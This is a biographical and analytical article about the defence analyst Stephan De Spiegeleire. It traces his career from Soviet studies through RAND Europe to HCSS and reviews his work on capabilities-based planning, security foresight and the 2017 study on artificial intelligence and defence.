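# Stephan De Spiegeleire: career in defence planning and work on artificial intelligence

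## From Soviet studies to RAND Europe, 1984 to 2005

Stephan De Spiegeleire is a security analyst and principal scientist at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute. He trained as a specialist on the Soviet Union, spent about ten years at the RAND Corporation, and moved to The Hague in the mid-2000s to work on how governments prepare their armed forces for a future they cannot predict. In 2017 he, Matthijs Maas and Tim Sweijs published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, a study of what AI could mean for a country with modest armed forces. He has since used AI tools in his research on Russia.

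Defence planning connects these subjects. It means deciding years ahead which forces, equipment and skills a country will need and can afford. A frigate or fighter aircraft can take a decade to buy and then serves for several more, so anyone ordering one today has to predict the wars and technology of the 2040s. A planner who ignores AI will have wasted a great deal of public money if AI changes what such equipment is worth before it is retired.

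### Education and the first RAND years

The fullest record of De Spiegeleire's early career is *Stephan De Spiegeleire*, a curriculum vitae with dates on the website of European Forum Alpbach, an Austrian conference. He earned a bachelor's degree in Slavic philology, the study of Slavic languages and texts, from KU Leuven in Belgium in 1984. He then earned two master's degrees in international affairs, from the Graduate Institute in Geneva in 1986 and from Columbia University in New York in 1987.

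In 1993 he became a Candidate in Philosophy (C.Phil.) in political science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a title for doctoral students who have passed their examinations but not completed the dissertation. According to his profile as a non-resident scholar at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, he passed both examinations with distinction and expected to finish the dissertation "in the near future". The same profile lists work from 2017, at least 24 years after the C.Phil., and no profile lists a doctorate.

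His first dated post, in 1988 and 1989, was at the Defence Study Centre of the Royal Defence College in Brussels. In 1989 he moved to Santa Monica, California, as a fellow at the Center for Russia and Eurasia of RAND, a nonprofit policy research institution. RAND grew out of a US Army Air Forces project after the Second World War, and defence is still a large part of its work. The dates suggest that he worked at RAND while studying at nearby UCLA.

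The Soviet Union broke up halfway through this fellowship, and RAND's papers from the period suggest how fast the questions changed. Azrael (1991), in *The Soviet nationality front*, put nuclear proliferation and Russian fascism among the main dangers to the United States as the Soviet republics pushed for independence. Warner (1992), in *The decline of the Soviet military*, concluded that the Soviet armed forces could no longer project substantial conventional power against the West. Warner worried most that central authority would collapse and disaffected units would use nuclear weapons without authorisation. De Spiegeleire wrote neither paper, but Warner's conclusion bears directly on his later field. Western European armies had spent four decades planning for a large conventional attack from the east, and if that attack was no longer possible, defence planners had to work out what the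 armies were for.

### Ebenhausen and Paris

From 1993 to 1996 De Spiegeleire worked at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), an institute then based in Ebenhausen, near Munich, that advises the German parliament and government on foreign and security policy. He belonged to the department for Eastern Europe and the former Soviet republics and headed a working group on policy analysis and methodology. His interest in method lasted longer than his interest in any one country. The main product of his time at SWP was *Post-Soviet Puzzles*, a multi-volume collection on the political economy of the former Soviet Union that he and Klaus Segbers edited in 1995, listed in his online Zotero bibliography, *Stephan's pubs*. One volume covers the new geopolitical and territorial units emerging from the former Soviet Union and includes theories and methods as well as case studies.

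In 1996 he went to Paris as a senior research fellow at the Institute for Security Studies of the Western European Union (WEU), where he covered European defence and relations with Russia and Ukraine. The WEU was a defence organisation whose members were formally obliged to help each other at least as much as NATO allies are, but they left territorial defence to NATO. By the 1990s the WEU concentrated on peacekeeping and humanitarian operations. Its institute, which supplied research and advice, became an agency of the European Union in January 2002 (Gnesotto 2004, *EU Security and Defence Policy*).

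The most substantial publication of the Paris years, *From Decoupling to Recoupling* (Danilov and De Spiegeleire, 1998), came out of a joint project with the Institute of Europe in Moscow. It argued for a direct security relationship between Russia and Western Europe. The title refers to an old Western fear that Moscow wanted to "decouple" Western Europe from the United States. Danilov and De Spiegeleire doubted that Moscow had ever wanted this. They reasoned that a Soviet leadership trying to split the alliance would have encouraged Western Europeans to build their own defence, and they quoted a leading Soviet specialist who could not find a single instance of such encouragement in the post-war period. This evidence is decent but narrow, because Moscow had other ways to influence the alliance, and Danilov and De Spiegeleire accepted that it exploited policy differences between Washington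 and the Europeans.

They based their case for cooperation in the 1990s on complementary needs. The WEU was too weak to run a large military operation, so Moscow had little reason to fear it. Western Europeans were also short of communications, strategic intelligence and long-haul air transport, while Russia had reconnaissance satellites and heavy transport aircraft. Russia was already supplying satellite images to the WEU's centre at Torrejón in Spain, and the two sides had an agreement on the use of Russian transport aircraft in peacekeeping and humanitarian operations.

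Formal ties developed more slowly. In October 1995 Andrei Kozyrev, the Russian foreign minister, proposed a consultative council between Russia and the WEU. Javier Solana, who then chaired the WEU's council of ministers, replied that members had noted the idea "but not as one to pursue in the immediate future". None of the WEU's existing forms of participation suited Russia. Danilov and De Spiegeleire suggested either reviving a modified version of an older consultation forum or attaching the WEU's talks with Russia to the better-established talks between Russia and the EU.

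They sketched four ways in which the relationship might develop:

- modest practical cooperation, as in 1998;
- deals between Russia and a few large states, such as the planned regular meetings of France, Germany and Russia;
- a low-level formal link between Russia and the WEU;
- a merger of the WEU's and the EU's separate dialogues with Moscow.

They thought deals among a few large states had advantages but tended to undermine the credibility of organisations in which every member has a say. Merging the dialogues would allow a more comprehensive approach to security. The obvious objection was that any direct link with Moscow would weaken the one with Washington. They answered by treating the transatlantic link as indispensable and the Russian one as an addition, but this was more a statement of intent than an argument that the two would never conflict.

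By this point, De Spiegeleire's subject had changed from Soviet intentions to what European forces could and could not do. The practical case depends on those abilities and limits, and Soviet intentions take up a few pages of history.

### RAND Europe

In 1999 De Spiegeleire returned to RAND in Santa Monica as an associate political scientist. In 2000 he moved to the Leiden office of RAND Europe, in the Netherlands, as deputy programme director for defence and security. RAND Europe now works from Cambridge, Brussels and The Hague. The timing was good for a European defence analyst, because EU governments had to find troops and equipment for a new crisis management force. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, they had set a goal at Helsinki in 1999 of being able to deploy a corps-sized force quickly by 2003.

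De Spiegeleire's own part in this is hard to establish. His profiles give his job title but mention no defence-planning project from Leiden, and the publications that can be traced deal with related subjects. In 2002 he, Thomas Carver and Ingrid Geesink produced a set of scenarios for Russia up to 2010, published jointly by RAND Europe and the bank ING Barings. In the same year he contributed to *Quick Scan of Post 9/11 National Counter Terrorism Policymaking and Implementation* (van de Linde, O'Brien et al., 2002), which the Dutch Ministry of Justice had commissioned to help European countries coordinate better. The study compared the Netherlands with Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. It described each government's first reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, its institutions for fighting terrorism, and selected parts of its policy.

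He continued to work on Russia. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA, 2003) thanked him for a joint presentation on how Europeans saw future cooperation with Moscow. In June 2003 he gave a paper in Rome, "Recoupling Russia: Staying the Course", which is included in the Istituto Affari Internazionali's conference collection *The Italian Presidency of the EU* (2003). Italy was about to take over the EU's rotating presidency, and Silvio Berlusconi's government wanted to upgrade relations with Russia, possibly through a new consultative council in Brussels. De Spiegeleire had been looking for institutional openings of this kind in 1998, but he now advised against them.

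His reason was that the existing institutions achieved little. Russia and the EU held two summits a year, along with meetings of ministers, officials and parliamentarians, and an EU document counted almost forty bodies in which the Union dealt with Russia. The EU had also adopted a "common strategy" on Russia, partly to make its policy more coherent. De Spiegeleire found little sign that the strategy had done this. It had produced one joint action, on non-proliferation and disarmament, and had left the EU's aid programmes largely unchanged. He wanted the Italians to pick a few visible projects in energy, ecology, disarmament and youth exchange, and to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, before talking about anything more ambitious.

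The more original part of the paper is about how the member states organised their policy towards Russia. Each of the fifteen ran its own, with a thin common layer on top, and De Spiegeleire blamed the waste in this arrangement more than any lack of central authority. As an example, he claimed that Britain, France and Germany alone had a larger diplomatic presence in Russia than the United States. By his own figures, the three countries had nine posts to the Americans' four, but 384 home-based diplomatic staff to the Americans' 429. Their staff outnumbered the Americans only if one adds their expatriate or Russian employees, and he gave no matching American figures for either group. His point about duplication still holds, because three embassies reporting on the same city will repeat one another's work whatever the totals.

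De Spiegeleire modelled his remedy on NATO's defence planning procedure. At the time, allies answered a yearly questionnaire about their forces, and the alliance checked the answers against goals its members had set together. He proposed that member states similarly list their diplomatic resources in Russia, look for overlaps and gaps, and then share out tasks such as political reporting and consular work. The proposal is a small part of a paper on another subject, but it is the clearest sign from these years that the Russia specialist was starting to think like a force planner.

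The paper's forecasts proved only partly right. De Spiegeleire correctly expected no major upheaval in Russian politics before Vladimir Putin's second term ended in 2008. He also thought it unlikely that Putin would abandon a pragmatic foreign policy. He mentioned Chechnya, limits on free speech and an unreformed security apparatus, but judged that none of these called for a fundamental change in European policy. Tim Sweijs, the research director of HCSS, later wrote that "many of us in the West" had misunderstood or misjudged Russian decision-making, and his list of examples began with Putin's Munich speech in 2007 and the war with Georgia in 2008. De Spiegeleire's own view had hardened by 2015, when he published a study titled *From Assertiveness to Aggression*.

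### Where the biographies disagree

Sources differ on De Spiegeleire's final position at RAND Europe. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies says he finished as director for defence and security, while his Alpbach curriculum vitae lists him as deputy programme director for the whole period from 2000 to 2005. The programme of the Rome conference confirms that he was deputy programme director in June 2003. He may have been promoted later, but the curriculum vitae doesn't mention a promotion, even though it is recent enough to include publications from 2011.

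The second disagreement is about when he moved to Dutch institutes. The James Martin Center gives 2004, and European Forum Alpbach gives 2005. He was already working in Leiden, so neither date marks his arrival in the Netherlands. His curriculum vitae is the better guide here because it lists the years of every post and shows no gap between RAND and his next employer.

The third is a plain error. Kyiv Security Forum's speaker profile, *Stephan De Spiegeleire*, has him at RAND from 1989 to 1999, but he spent six of those years in Ebenhausen and Paris, and the counter-terrorism study and the Rome programme both place him at RAND after 1999. The HCSS profile correctly puts his time at RAND at nearly ten years, with interruptions for the German and French posts, and somebody may have counted ten years forward from 1989 without allowing for the interruptions. The curriculum vitae gives four years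 in the first stint and about six in the second, which ended in 2005, when he became director of defence transformation in The Hague.

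## Defence planning and foresight in The Hague, 2005 to 2016

### HCSS and TNO

After RAND Europe, De Spiegeleire joined TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research. In 2011 he said it had 4,000 scientists, about a quarter of them working on defence and security. TNO has been a partner of the Dutch defence ministry since the early 1950s, according to TNO's *Future Force Conference Report 2015* (2015).

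HCSS began inside TNO. In 2003 TNO and the Clingendael Institute, which studies international relations, agreed to run a joint unit called the Clingendael Centre for Strategic Studies, and Rob de Wijk, a professor at Leiden, started it with a small team. HCSS (2014) dates its founding to March 2007. De Spiegeleire wrote in *Making the leap* (2011), the first post on his blog, that TNO created HCSS because the Dutch government wanted more strategic analysis. HCSS reports that its six managers now own all the shares.

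HCSS gets its income from contracts and research grants. In an anniversary essay for HCSS in 2017, De Spiegeleire wrote that it had survived its first decade without institutional support from the government. It has still depended heavily on government work. According to HCSS's *Client Overview 2022* (2023), the Dutch foreign and defence ministries were among its largest clients that year, while the Dutch police, TNO and the Pentagon's Minerva programme for social science each paid between €100,000 and €500,000. Because HCSS advises ministries that fund it, it has a reason to soften its criticism of them. De Spiegeleire was concerned instead that customers mostly pay for answers to small questions. He complained in 2011 that the market for models of missile defence was far larger than the market for models that weigh missile defence against everything else a ministry could buy.

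By 2011 De Spiegeleire had moved from director of defence transformation to senior scientist. By 2017 he was principal scientist at HCSS and, according to the James Martin Center, also a senior adviser at TNO. In February 2011 he said he had spent seven years in TNO's "ecosystem", which supports 2004 as his starting date. Since 2006 he has also taught at Webster University in Leiden, and European Forum Alpbach lists his courses there as war and diplomacy, Russian history and security policy analysis.

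HCSS announced, probably in 2016, that he would spend three months with Australia's defence department. The vice chief of the Australian defence force had invited him to work with the group that designs the country's future forces, with its defence scientists and with the National Security College in Canberra. He went on behalf of both HCSS and TNO, under a research agreement between the Dutch and Australian governments.

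### Capabilities-based planning

Most of his work in these years builds on capabilities-based planning, which means planning forces around what they must be able to do in many possible situations, instead of around one expected enemy. In the standard definition, written by Paul Davis of RAND, the planner doesn't know what is coming and can't afford everything. De Spiegeleire, van Hooft and colleagues (2009), in *Closing the Loop*, called the method the "gold standard" of defence planning. In outline, it has five steps.

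1. Political leaders set objectives, such as how far from home the forces should be able to operate and how many operations they should sustain at once, and they set a budget.
2. Planners write a varied set of scenarios. Britain had more than 40 by 2009, while France made little use of them.
3. For each scenario, planners work out the tasks, such as clearing mines from a harbour or flying a battalion to another continent.
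4. They put together several possible forces and judge how well each would do the tasks in every scenario.
5. They choose a force they can afford that does well enough across the set.

The following example is invented. Two forces cost the same, and planners score each from 0 to 10 in three scenarios.

| | Attack on an ally | Distant evacuation | Flood and cyberattack at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, heavy armour | 9 | 2 | 2 |
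| Option B, mixed force | 6 | 6 | 5 |

A planner who is sure the first scenario will happen buys A, but one who has no idea which scenario will happen buys B, because it has a higher average score (5.7 against 4.3) and a higher worst score (5 against 2).

Between these two cases, the better choice depends on the probability of an attack on an ally. If that probability is *p* and the other two scenarios share the rest equally, the expected score of A is 2 + 7*p* and that of B is 5.5 + 0.5*p*. A scores higher once *p* passes 7/13, or about 54 per cent. A planner who goes by averages can therefore buy the specialised force well before an attack is certain, while one who mainly fears the worst outcome will stay with B at much higher values of *p*.

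Critics worry that planning for everything makes priorities unclear when one threat is obvious. Correia (2019), in *Military Capabilities and the Strategic Planning Conundrum*, argued that vague definitions of capability make plans subjective and that planners should take more account of threat and time. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made this concern more pressing. Mattelaer (2023) described NATO planners working on a new family of strategic and regional defence plans, and forces preparing to "fight tonight" if necessary. The Atlantic Council also says that NATO has had to prioritise the threat of conflict with Russia again.

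The reply is that the method still takes threats into account. Planners test forces against scenarios and can give a high weight to one they think very likely, which in the example leads them to choose A. Equipment also stays in use longer than planners can usually be sure who the enemy is.

The second point is right, but the ministries' own record is a problem for the method's defenders. De Spiegeleire and colleagues found in 2009 that concern about defending territory against an expansionist state had disappeared from the planning documents of every country they examined. Russia annexed Crimea five years later. These countries had largely adopted capabilities-based planning, whose wide set of scenarios should have guarded against this omission. De Spiegeleire shared the prevailing view, and in 2011 described territorial defence as "generally recognized as old-fashioned".

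### Work for the Dutch government

The Dutch National Security Strategy of 2007 applied similar thinking to the whole government. It set out a common method for comparing risks as different as terrorism, cybercrime, failing states and global warming. Civil servants and researchers estimated the probability and impact of each risk, then identified which capabilities the government should adjust. The government ran the exercise every year as part of its budget cycle, so that the results could influence spending.

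The Kyiv Security Forum calls De Spiegeleire a "father" of this strategy in its speaker profile. He made a smaller claim in the 2017 essay, where he wrote that the government had asked the Clingendael Centre to play "a key role" and credited the institute rather than himself. "Father" is therefore best read as a compliment typical of speaker biographies.

De Spiegeleire wrote "Who Says Generals Can't Dance?", a piece on strategic agility, for the Future Policy Survey, the defence review of 2010. His Alpbach curriculum vitae lists the piece as a publication of the defence ministry. HCSS also belonged to the core group that led the two-year review. The group drew up several profiles for the future Dutch armed forces, worked out the equipment and units for each under three budgets, and tested the profiles against strategic criteria. It left the choice between them to politicians.

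### Comparing defence ministries

*Closing the Loop* was part of the preparation for that review. The Dutch defence ministry wanted to know how others turn political goals into forces and then check whether those forces achieve them. De Spiegeleire and colleagues compared the defence ministries of Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France and the United Kingdom, and added the UN's World Food Programme because it works in the same crisis zones. The loop of the title runs from political objectives through planning guidance and capabilities to measures of performance, and back to the politicians, who can revise their ambitions or the budget.

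None of the six had closed it. France and Britain came nearest, but the team found little or no explicit evidence that results ever led politicians to change course. The link from guidance to capabilities was the strongest, but even there expert judgement dominated. This left room for what the team called logrolling, in which the army, navy and air force let one another keep their favourite projects. The team worked from public documents and accepted that it may have missed connections that ministries keep secret, though a parliament could not use connections hidden from it.

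The most surprising comparison was with the food agency, which could deploy 95 per cent of its personnel while NATO members struggled to reach a target of 20 per cent. The two figures measure rather different things, because armies keep many people in training or in reserve for wars that may never come. The agency's planning is a more useful example. It covered the capabilities of the communities the agency expected to help as well as its own, and the authors thought Western forces could do the same in fragile states.

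They also noticed that defence ministries seldom learned from one another, and De Spiegeleire made this the subject of *Taking the Battle Upstream*. A version dates from July 2011, and the US National Defense University published it in September 2012. In 2003 he had presented NATO's planning procedure as a model for European diplomacy, but by now he thought its direct effect on national forces was disappointing. NATO told its members what it wanted but paid little attention to how they decided what to buy, although those decisions determine which forces exist when a crisis comes.

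In *Taking the Battle Upstream*, De Spiegeleire (2012) proposed that NATO collect and publish systematic comparisons of how its members plan, as the OECD does for education and health. He distinguished rankings, which need agreed measures of success and tend to offend the countries ranked last, from descriptions of how countries differ. His main evidence that such comparisons would be informative was a McKinsey study of 33 countries, in which the share of fighting troops in the armed forces ranged from 16 to 54 per cent and the cost of maintenance per unit of equipment output from $2,000 to $104,000. Accounting differences probably explain part of the fifty-fold gap in maintenance costs, and De Spiegeleire acknowledged that making such data comparable would take much more work.

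The Dutch defence ministry was already doing some of this. It had adopted a guide to such comparisons in 2006, had trained about 100 staff in the method, and required a study of whether a comparison was feasible before any new policy initiative. De Spiegeleire reported that several comparisons had changed decisions, though HCSS did such work itself and so had an interest in that conclusion.

In autumn 2011 the RUSI Journal published De Spiegeleire's *Ten Trends in Capability Planning for Defence and Security*. He judged that Western defence ministries were getting better at capabilities-based planning but needed to do more (De Spiegeleire, 2011). He had given talks under the same title, and one trend he stressed in connection with them was that the word "capability" was taking on a wider meaning. Ministries once used it to mean equipment, and later included training, doctrine and leadership.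 Several ministries' first instinct against roadside bombs, for example, was to buy armoured vehicles, but better training and tactics sometimes offered more security for the money. He wanted to widen the word further to include diplomats, aid workers and eventually people outside government.

### Security foresight

Planning of this kind needs scenarios, which come from security foresight, the structured study of several possible futures to inform security policy. In *STRONG in the 21st Century*, De Spiegeleire, Sweijs and colleagues (2010) strongly criticised how analysts practised it. They cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had checked some 82,000 predictions by about 300 political and economic experts and found them barely more accurate than random guessing. They also complained that forecasters extrapolate from the latest news, copy one another and focus on threats over opportunities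 because alarming forecasts sell.

As a first remedy, HCSS built a database, Metafore, of more than 3,000 foresight studies in five languages, and used text-mining software to find the main themes and the links between them. A companion tool used neural networks to gather new material from the internet every day, an early case of machine reading at the institute. Combined forecasts tend to be more accurate than individual ones, but mainly when the forecasts are diverse. If forecasters copy one another, as De Spiegeleire and his colleagues said they do, the database may contain far fewer independent opinions than studies. The team tried to correct for this by paying special attention to outliers.

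The second remedy was to admit ignorance and plan for it. They advised organisations to delay irreversible decisions until better information arrived, and to invest modestly in several options in the meantime. In the invented example, a planner might buy the mixed force now and pay a little extra to keep the skills needed to expand the armour later. This works only if the expansion can be completed before the threat arrives, which is hard when a frigate takes ten years to obtain.

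HCSS's *Assessing Assertions of Assertiveness* (2014), which the James Martin Center lists among De Spiegeleire's publications, also tested the common belief that China and Russia were becoming more assertive. The researchers assembled several new datasets and compared what the two governments said with what they did. A later study in the series, *Great Power Assertivitis* (2016), defines a country as becoming more assertive when either its actual or its professed power increases.

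On these measures the belief was correct. China's assertiveness had grown by about 50 per cent since 1979. Russia's started from a higher level and rose markedly after Vladimir Putin began his third term as president in 2012. Both countries were more assertive in their actions than in their words. HCSS added that non-confrontational forms of assertiveness still outweighed aggressive ones, but warned that a growing willingness to engage in brinkmanship made an event like the Cuban missile crisis more likely.

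It is unclear whether software coded the data for 2014. HCSS confirms automated coding only for the 2016 study, which used large datasets that track interactions between states day by day. The method matters for a trend that begins in 1979 because programs that compile such data from news reports can mistake growth in reporting for growth in conflict. Human coders are slower and bring their own judgements about what counts as assertive.

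### The defence and security ecosystem

By the mid-2010s De Spiegeleire and HCSS were applying the wider idea of capability to society as a whole. They used the term "defence and security ecosystem" for the network of companies, citizens, researchers and public bodies that can contribute to security alongside the armed forces. HCSS borrowed "ecosystem" from biology and business management, and according to De Spiegeleire, HCSS was the first to apply the term to defence. General Tom Middendorp, the Dutch chief of defence, adopted it in 2015.

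de Jong, Oosterveld and colleagues (2016), in *Better Together*, with De Spiegeleire among the eight authors, gave the idea its fullest treatment in these years. They reasoned that digital technology had made cooperation much cheaper, while defence ministries still preferred long, formal and closed partnerships with organisations like themselves. They wanted ministries to treat the ability to cooperate as a capability, on a par with frigates and tanks, and to act as custodians of the ecosystem instead of trying to do everything alone.

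They tested this on three cases: InnoCentive, an online marketplace where organisations post research problems for outsiders to solve; communities of hackers; and Ushahidi, a crisis-mapping platform that volunteers used after the earthquake in Haiti. They called their findings "somewhat mixed". The new forms of cooperation were fast, cheap and easy to expand, but raised problems of quality, command and ethics. Open innovation looked the most promising, although it conflicts with the military habit of keeping specifications secret. They suggested using it for components while the ministry keeps control of how the components fit together.

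They nevertheless wrote that they could think of "no single force multiplier that comes even close" to cooperation. Three mixed cases are too little evidence for that claim, and none of them involved asking outsiders to fight. De Spiegeleire made an equally ambitious argument of his own in November 2016, when he told about 500 people at the European Defence Agency's annual conference that Europe should lead the move to a post-industrial form of armed force, according to HCSS's *Breakthrough speech at European Defense Agency* (2016). He and his co-authors had not yet explained how a ministry could keep track of so many partners, a problem that he, Maas and Sweijs hoped AI would help to solve.

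## The 2017 study of artificial intelligence and defence

### How the study came about

De Spiegeleire moved into AI through a study in HCSS's War Studies Program, which the Dutch defence ministry supported financially. De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs note in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (2017) that the ministry's research agenda for 2016 to 2020 had already stressed the importance of both AI and ecosystems.

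De Spiegeleire seems to have left no first-person account of why he took up AI. One likely reason is the ministry's interest. Another is an argument he had been making since at least 2010, when he and Peter Essens gave a conference paper on "post-industrial" armed forces. He thought the common picture of an armed force as uniformed soldiers with tanks, frigates and jets was left over from the industrial age. In 2017 he and his co-authors complained that writers on military AI kept this picture and simply added AI to it.

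The three authors say that they are not AI specialists, military professionals, defence planners or equipment buyers. They see this as partly an advantage, because it leaves them freer to question what an armed force is for. The disclaimer is odd for De Spiegeleire, whom others often describe as a planner. It is accurate in the narrow sense that he worked in research and advice, while ministries made the decisions. But he was hardly an outsider, having compared the planning systems of five defence ministries.

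### The grid

De Spiegeleire and colleagues define intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition they take from a Stanford research group. It covers people, animals and machines, and leaves aside whether a machine is conscious. They then distinguish three levels of AI:

- **Artificial narrow intelligence** equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks. Their examples include chess and Go programs, spam filters and machine translation.
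- **Artificial general intelligence** meets the full range of human performance across any task.
- **Artificial superintelligence** exceeds human intelligence across any task.

The scheme has no level that fits today's large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. Such a model can translate, write software and analyse a contract, so its abilities are too broad for the narrow level. It still does some things worse than people do, so it doesn't reach the general level.

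The authors set these levels against four layers of defence. This is their advice for the first two levels of AI, slightly reworded:

| Layer of defence | Who belongs to it | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Soldiers and others who carry out operations | Watch the leading countries and buy when a good opportunity comes up | Review whether the current force structure is robust |
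| Defence ministry | The organisation that supports them | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term challenges and opportunities |
| Whole government | Every public body with a part in security | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term challenges and opportunities |
| Ecosystem | Companies, citizens, researchers and others who could help | Explore new niches | Explore new niches |

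For superintelligence they recommend a dialogue with everyone concerned and a "fundamental rethink of defense". Some cells in the table, such as "Identify opportunities", contain only general advice that a ministry could come up with itself. The more substantial advice is that a small country should put its effort into the lower rows and, as AI improves, into the columns further to the right.

### What the authors advise

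Nearly all the existing work that De Spiegeleire and his co-authors found was about narrow AI for the armed forces. They looked at China, Israel, Russia and the United States. The United States had raised its spending on unmanned aircraft from $283 million in 2000 to $2.9 billion in 2016. They did not dispute most of what the Pentagon's science advisers recommended, but they criticized the advisers for wanting to insert AI into operations the armed forces already carried out, without asking whether AI might change what defence consists of.

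De Spiegeleire and his co-authors expected software that learns from data to take over parts of the defence ministry's recruitment, purchasing, stock control and eventually policy analysis. One of their twelve use cases comes from De Spiegeleire's own field, defence planning. Before a government buys a major capability, officials compare the options in such detail that they usually get through no more than three or four in 12 to 18 months. AI might make this analysis faster and more rigorous. The study doesn't explain how, but the gain could be large, because planners who compare so few options may never consider the best one.

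Another proposed use is in handovers between military units. A unit leaving a mission has little time to brief its replacement, and much of what it has learned is in badly organised files on different laptops. The authors suggest feeding all the reports to an AI system that the new unit can question throughout its tour. The suggestion has held up well, as language models are now routinely used to search and summarise documents, though someone still has to check the answers before lives depend on them.

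De Spiegeleire and his co-authors hoped AI would find links between policies that different government departments make in isolation. They asked, for example, whether the European officials who protect farmers from imports know how this affects young people in North Africa and, in turn, European security.

The authors expected most from the ecosystem. Companies such as Airbnb and Uber had grown by connecting outsiders who create value for one another, and the authors thought a defence ministry could do something similar with app developers, AI researchers, or farmers and fishermen with smartphones in unstable regions. Their main example is the Redirect Method, a project of Google's sister company Jigsaw. When people searched for phrases that Jigsaw associated with sympathy for Islamic State, it showed them advertisements for videos that undermined the group's message, such as testimony from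 former extremists. In a pilot of about two months, more than 300,000 people reached the videos, and searchers clicked three or four times as often as in a typical advertising campaign.

The authors suggest that Google was arguably more effective here than defence organisations had been with their traditional methods. The pilot can't support that claim because it measured clicks and viewing time, and a person can watch a video without changing their mind. Nobody knows how many recruits it stopped. The authors say only that it got some potential fighters "to at least look" at opposing views.

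De Spiegeleire and his co-authors expected civilian and military uses of AI to merge as the technology became more general. The sensors and data that help doctors predict disease might also help governments predict violence. They accepted that this would need public consent and an open debate about privacy. They also asked whether people should be comfortable with private companies controlling such tools, and wanted some form of public oversight.

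The study ends with seven recommendations. Several are general calls for dialogue and awareness, but one clearly reflects knowledge of how ministries buy things. The study recommends that ministries make sure new options without an advocate inside the organisation stand a chance against expensive projects with powerful backers.

### Should smaller allies leave combat AI to others?

The case for putting the money elsewhere depends on four premises:

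1. The great powers, above all the United States, will dominate AI for combat.
2. Combat AI will be extremely expensive.
3. Smaller allies can buy the results later, at better value than anything they could develop themselves.
4. AI for prevention and resilience is within a small country's reach and gives more security for the money.

Given the size of the Pentagon's budget, it was reasonable in 2017 to expect American dominance. The premise about cost is weaker. The authors infer it from past increases in the price of military equipment, and quote the engineer Norman Augustine's joke that by 2054 the whole American defence budget would buy a single aircraft. This is evidence about aircraft and similar equipment, whereas software can be copied at almost no cost and the computers it runs on have been getting cheaper for decades.

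One of the 2017 study's use cases is ALPHA, an AI pilot that repeatedly beat a retired US Air Force colonel in simulated dogfights in 2016. ALPHA needed no more computing power than a $29 Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. Later in 2017, HCSS's *Notitie Risico-Analyse in Onzekerheid* (a note on risk analysis under uncertainty) predicted that very cheap and numerous systems would in many cases beat very expensive and scarce ones. Its example was a swarm of small drones that makes costly high-tech platforms unnecessary.

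The war in Ukraine has confirmed much of that prediction. Both armies use small drones costing hundreds of dollars to destroy vehicles worth millions. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, but AI can let the drone navigate without it. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from between 10 and 20 per cent to around 70 or 80 per cent.

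In a hypothetical example, a drone costs $500 and hits its target 15 per cent of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. If an AI guidance module adds $200 to the price and raises the hit rate to 75 per cent, the drone costs 40 per cent more, but the cost per hit falls by about 70 per cent, to about $930.

In the study's defence, its authors blamed high prices partly on secrecy and on a market with only a few suppliers. Ukraine got round that market by turning to volunteers, start-ups and civilian electronics, which is very close to what the authors meant by an ecosystem. They also wrote that a small country cannot build a new generation of fighter jet but can apply open-source AI. They had conflict prevention in mind, but the same reasoning applies to drones. Cheap drones also have not replaced every expensive weapon, since a country under attack from ballistic missiles still needs interceptors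 that cost millions each.

This answer justifies the advice about partners, but not the advice to let others develop combat AI and buy it afterwards, at least for small drones. Each side in Ukraine keeps changing its jamming and its software, so a buyer who waits may get a product designed for last year's conditions. Buying later also depends on the ally being willing to sell and having stock to spare, and the study covers neither in much depth. The advice still makes sense for large platforms such as fighter jets, where no small country could compete anyway.

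The premise about prevention rests more on an analogy than on results. The authors compare defence with firefighting, and credit building codes more than better fire engines for the fact that modern cities rarely burn down. The comparison works well for some kinds of violence, but a hostile government, unlike a fire, looks for ways around preventive measures. Videos aimed at potential recruits also do not help once a neighbouring president has decided to invade. The authors still saw a need for forces that can intervene physically, and wanted a better balance between those forces and prevention. Their argument is therefore about how to spend additional money, and for the Netherlands the answer depends heavily on how likely a large war is. In 2017 most Western European governments thought it unlikely.

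### When general AI might arrive

Defence planners need at least a rough date for general AI, because the equipment they order now may still be in service when it arrives. The authors considered whether AI had passed a tipping point or might go through another "winter", a period of disappointment and funding cuts like those they date to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. They thought it had probably passed the tipping point, mainly because funding was larger and more varied than before, companies shared their methods openly, and the results were visible in everyday life.

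De Spiegeleire and his co-authors wrote that most experts expected general AI by the middle of the century, citing Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of four groups of researchers. The median answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2022, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The averages were much later, at 2036, 2081 and 2183, because some respondents gave very distant dates. The survey asked when machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is an easier standard than the study's definition of general AI as matching the full range of human performance at any task.

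The study acknowledged that such forecasts are worth little, citing a review of 95 predictions about AI which found that experts did no better than anyone else. Planners still had good reason to take the possibility seriously without a precise date, because a new ship would still be in service in 2040.

A frigate ordered when the study came out and delivered ten years later would have been in service for only thirteen years by 2040. The study's advice to review the current force in light of general AI is therefore important, but its cell in the grid is one of the least developed.

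### Superintelligence

The study opens with human evolution. People are slower and weaker than many animals and have no claws or venom, yet they came to dominate the planet. The authors cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who writes that about 200 genera of large land mammals existed some 70,000 years ago and only about half survived until farming began. They conclude that intelligence beat strength, and that extraordinary care is therefore needed if something more intelligent than people arrives. They agree with the analysts who expect major and "maybe even existential" threats from superintelligence.

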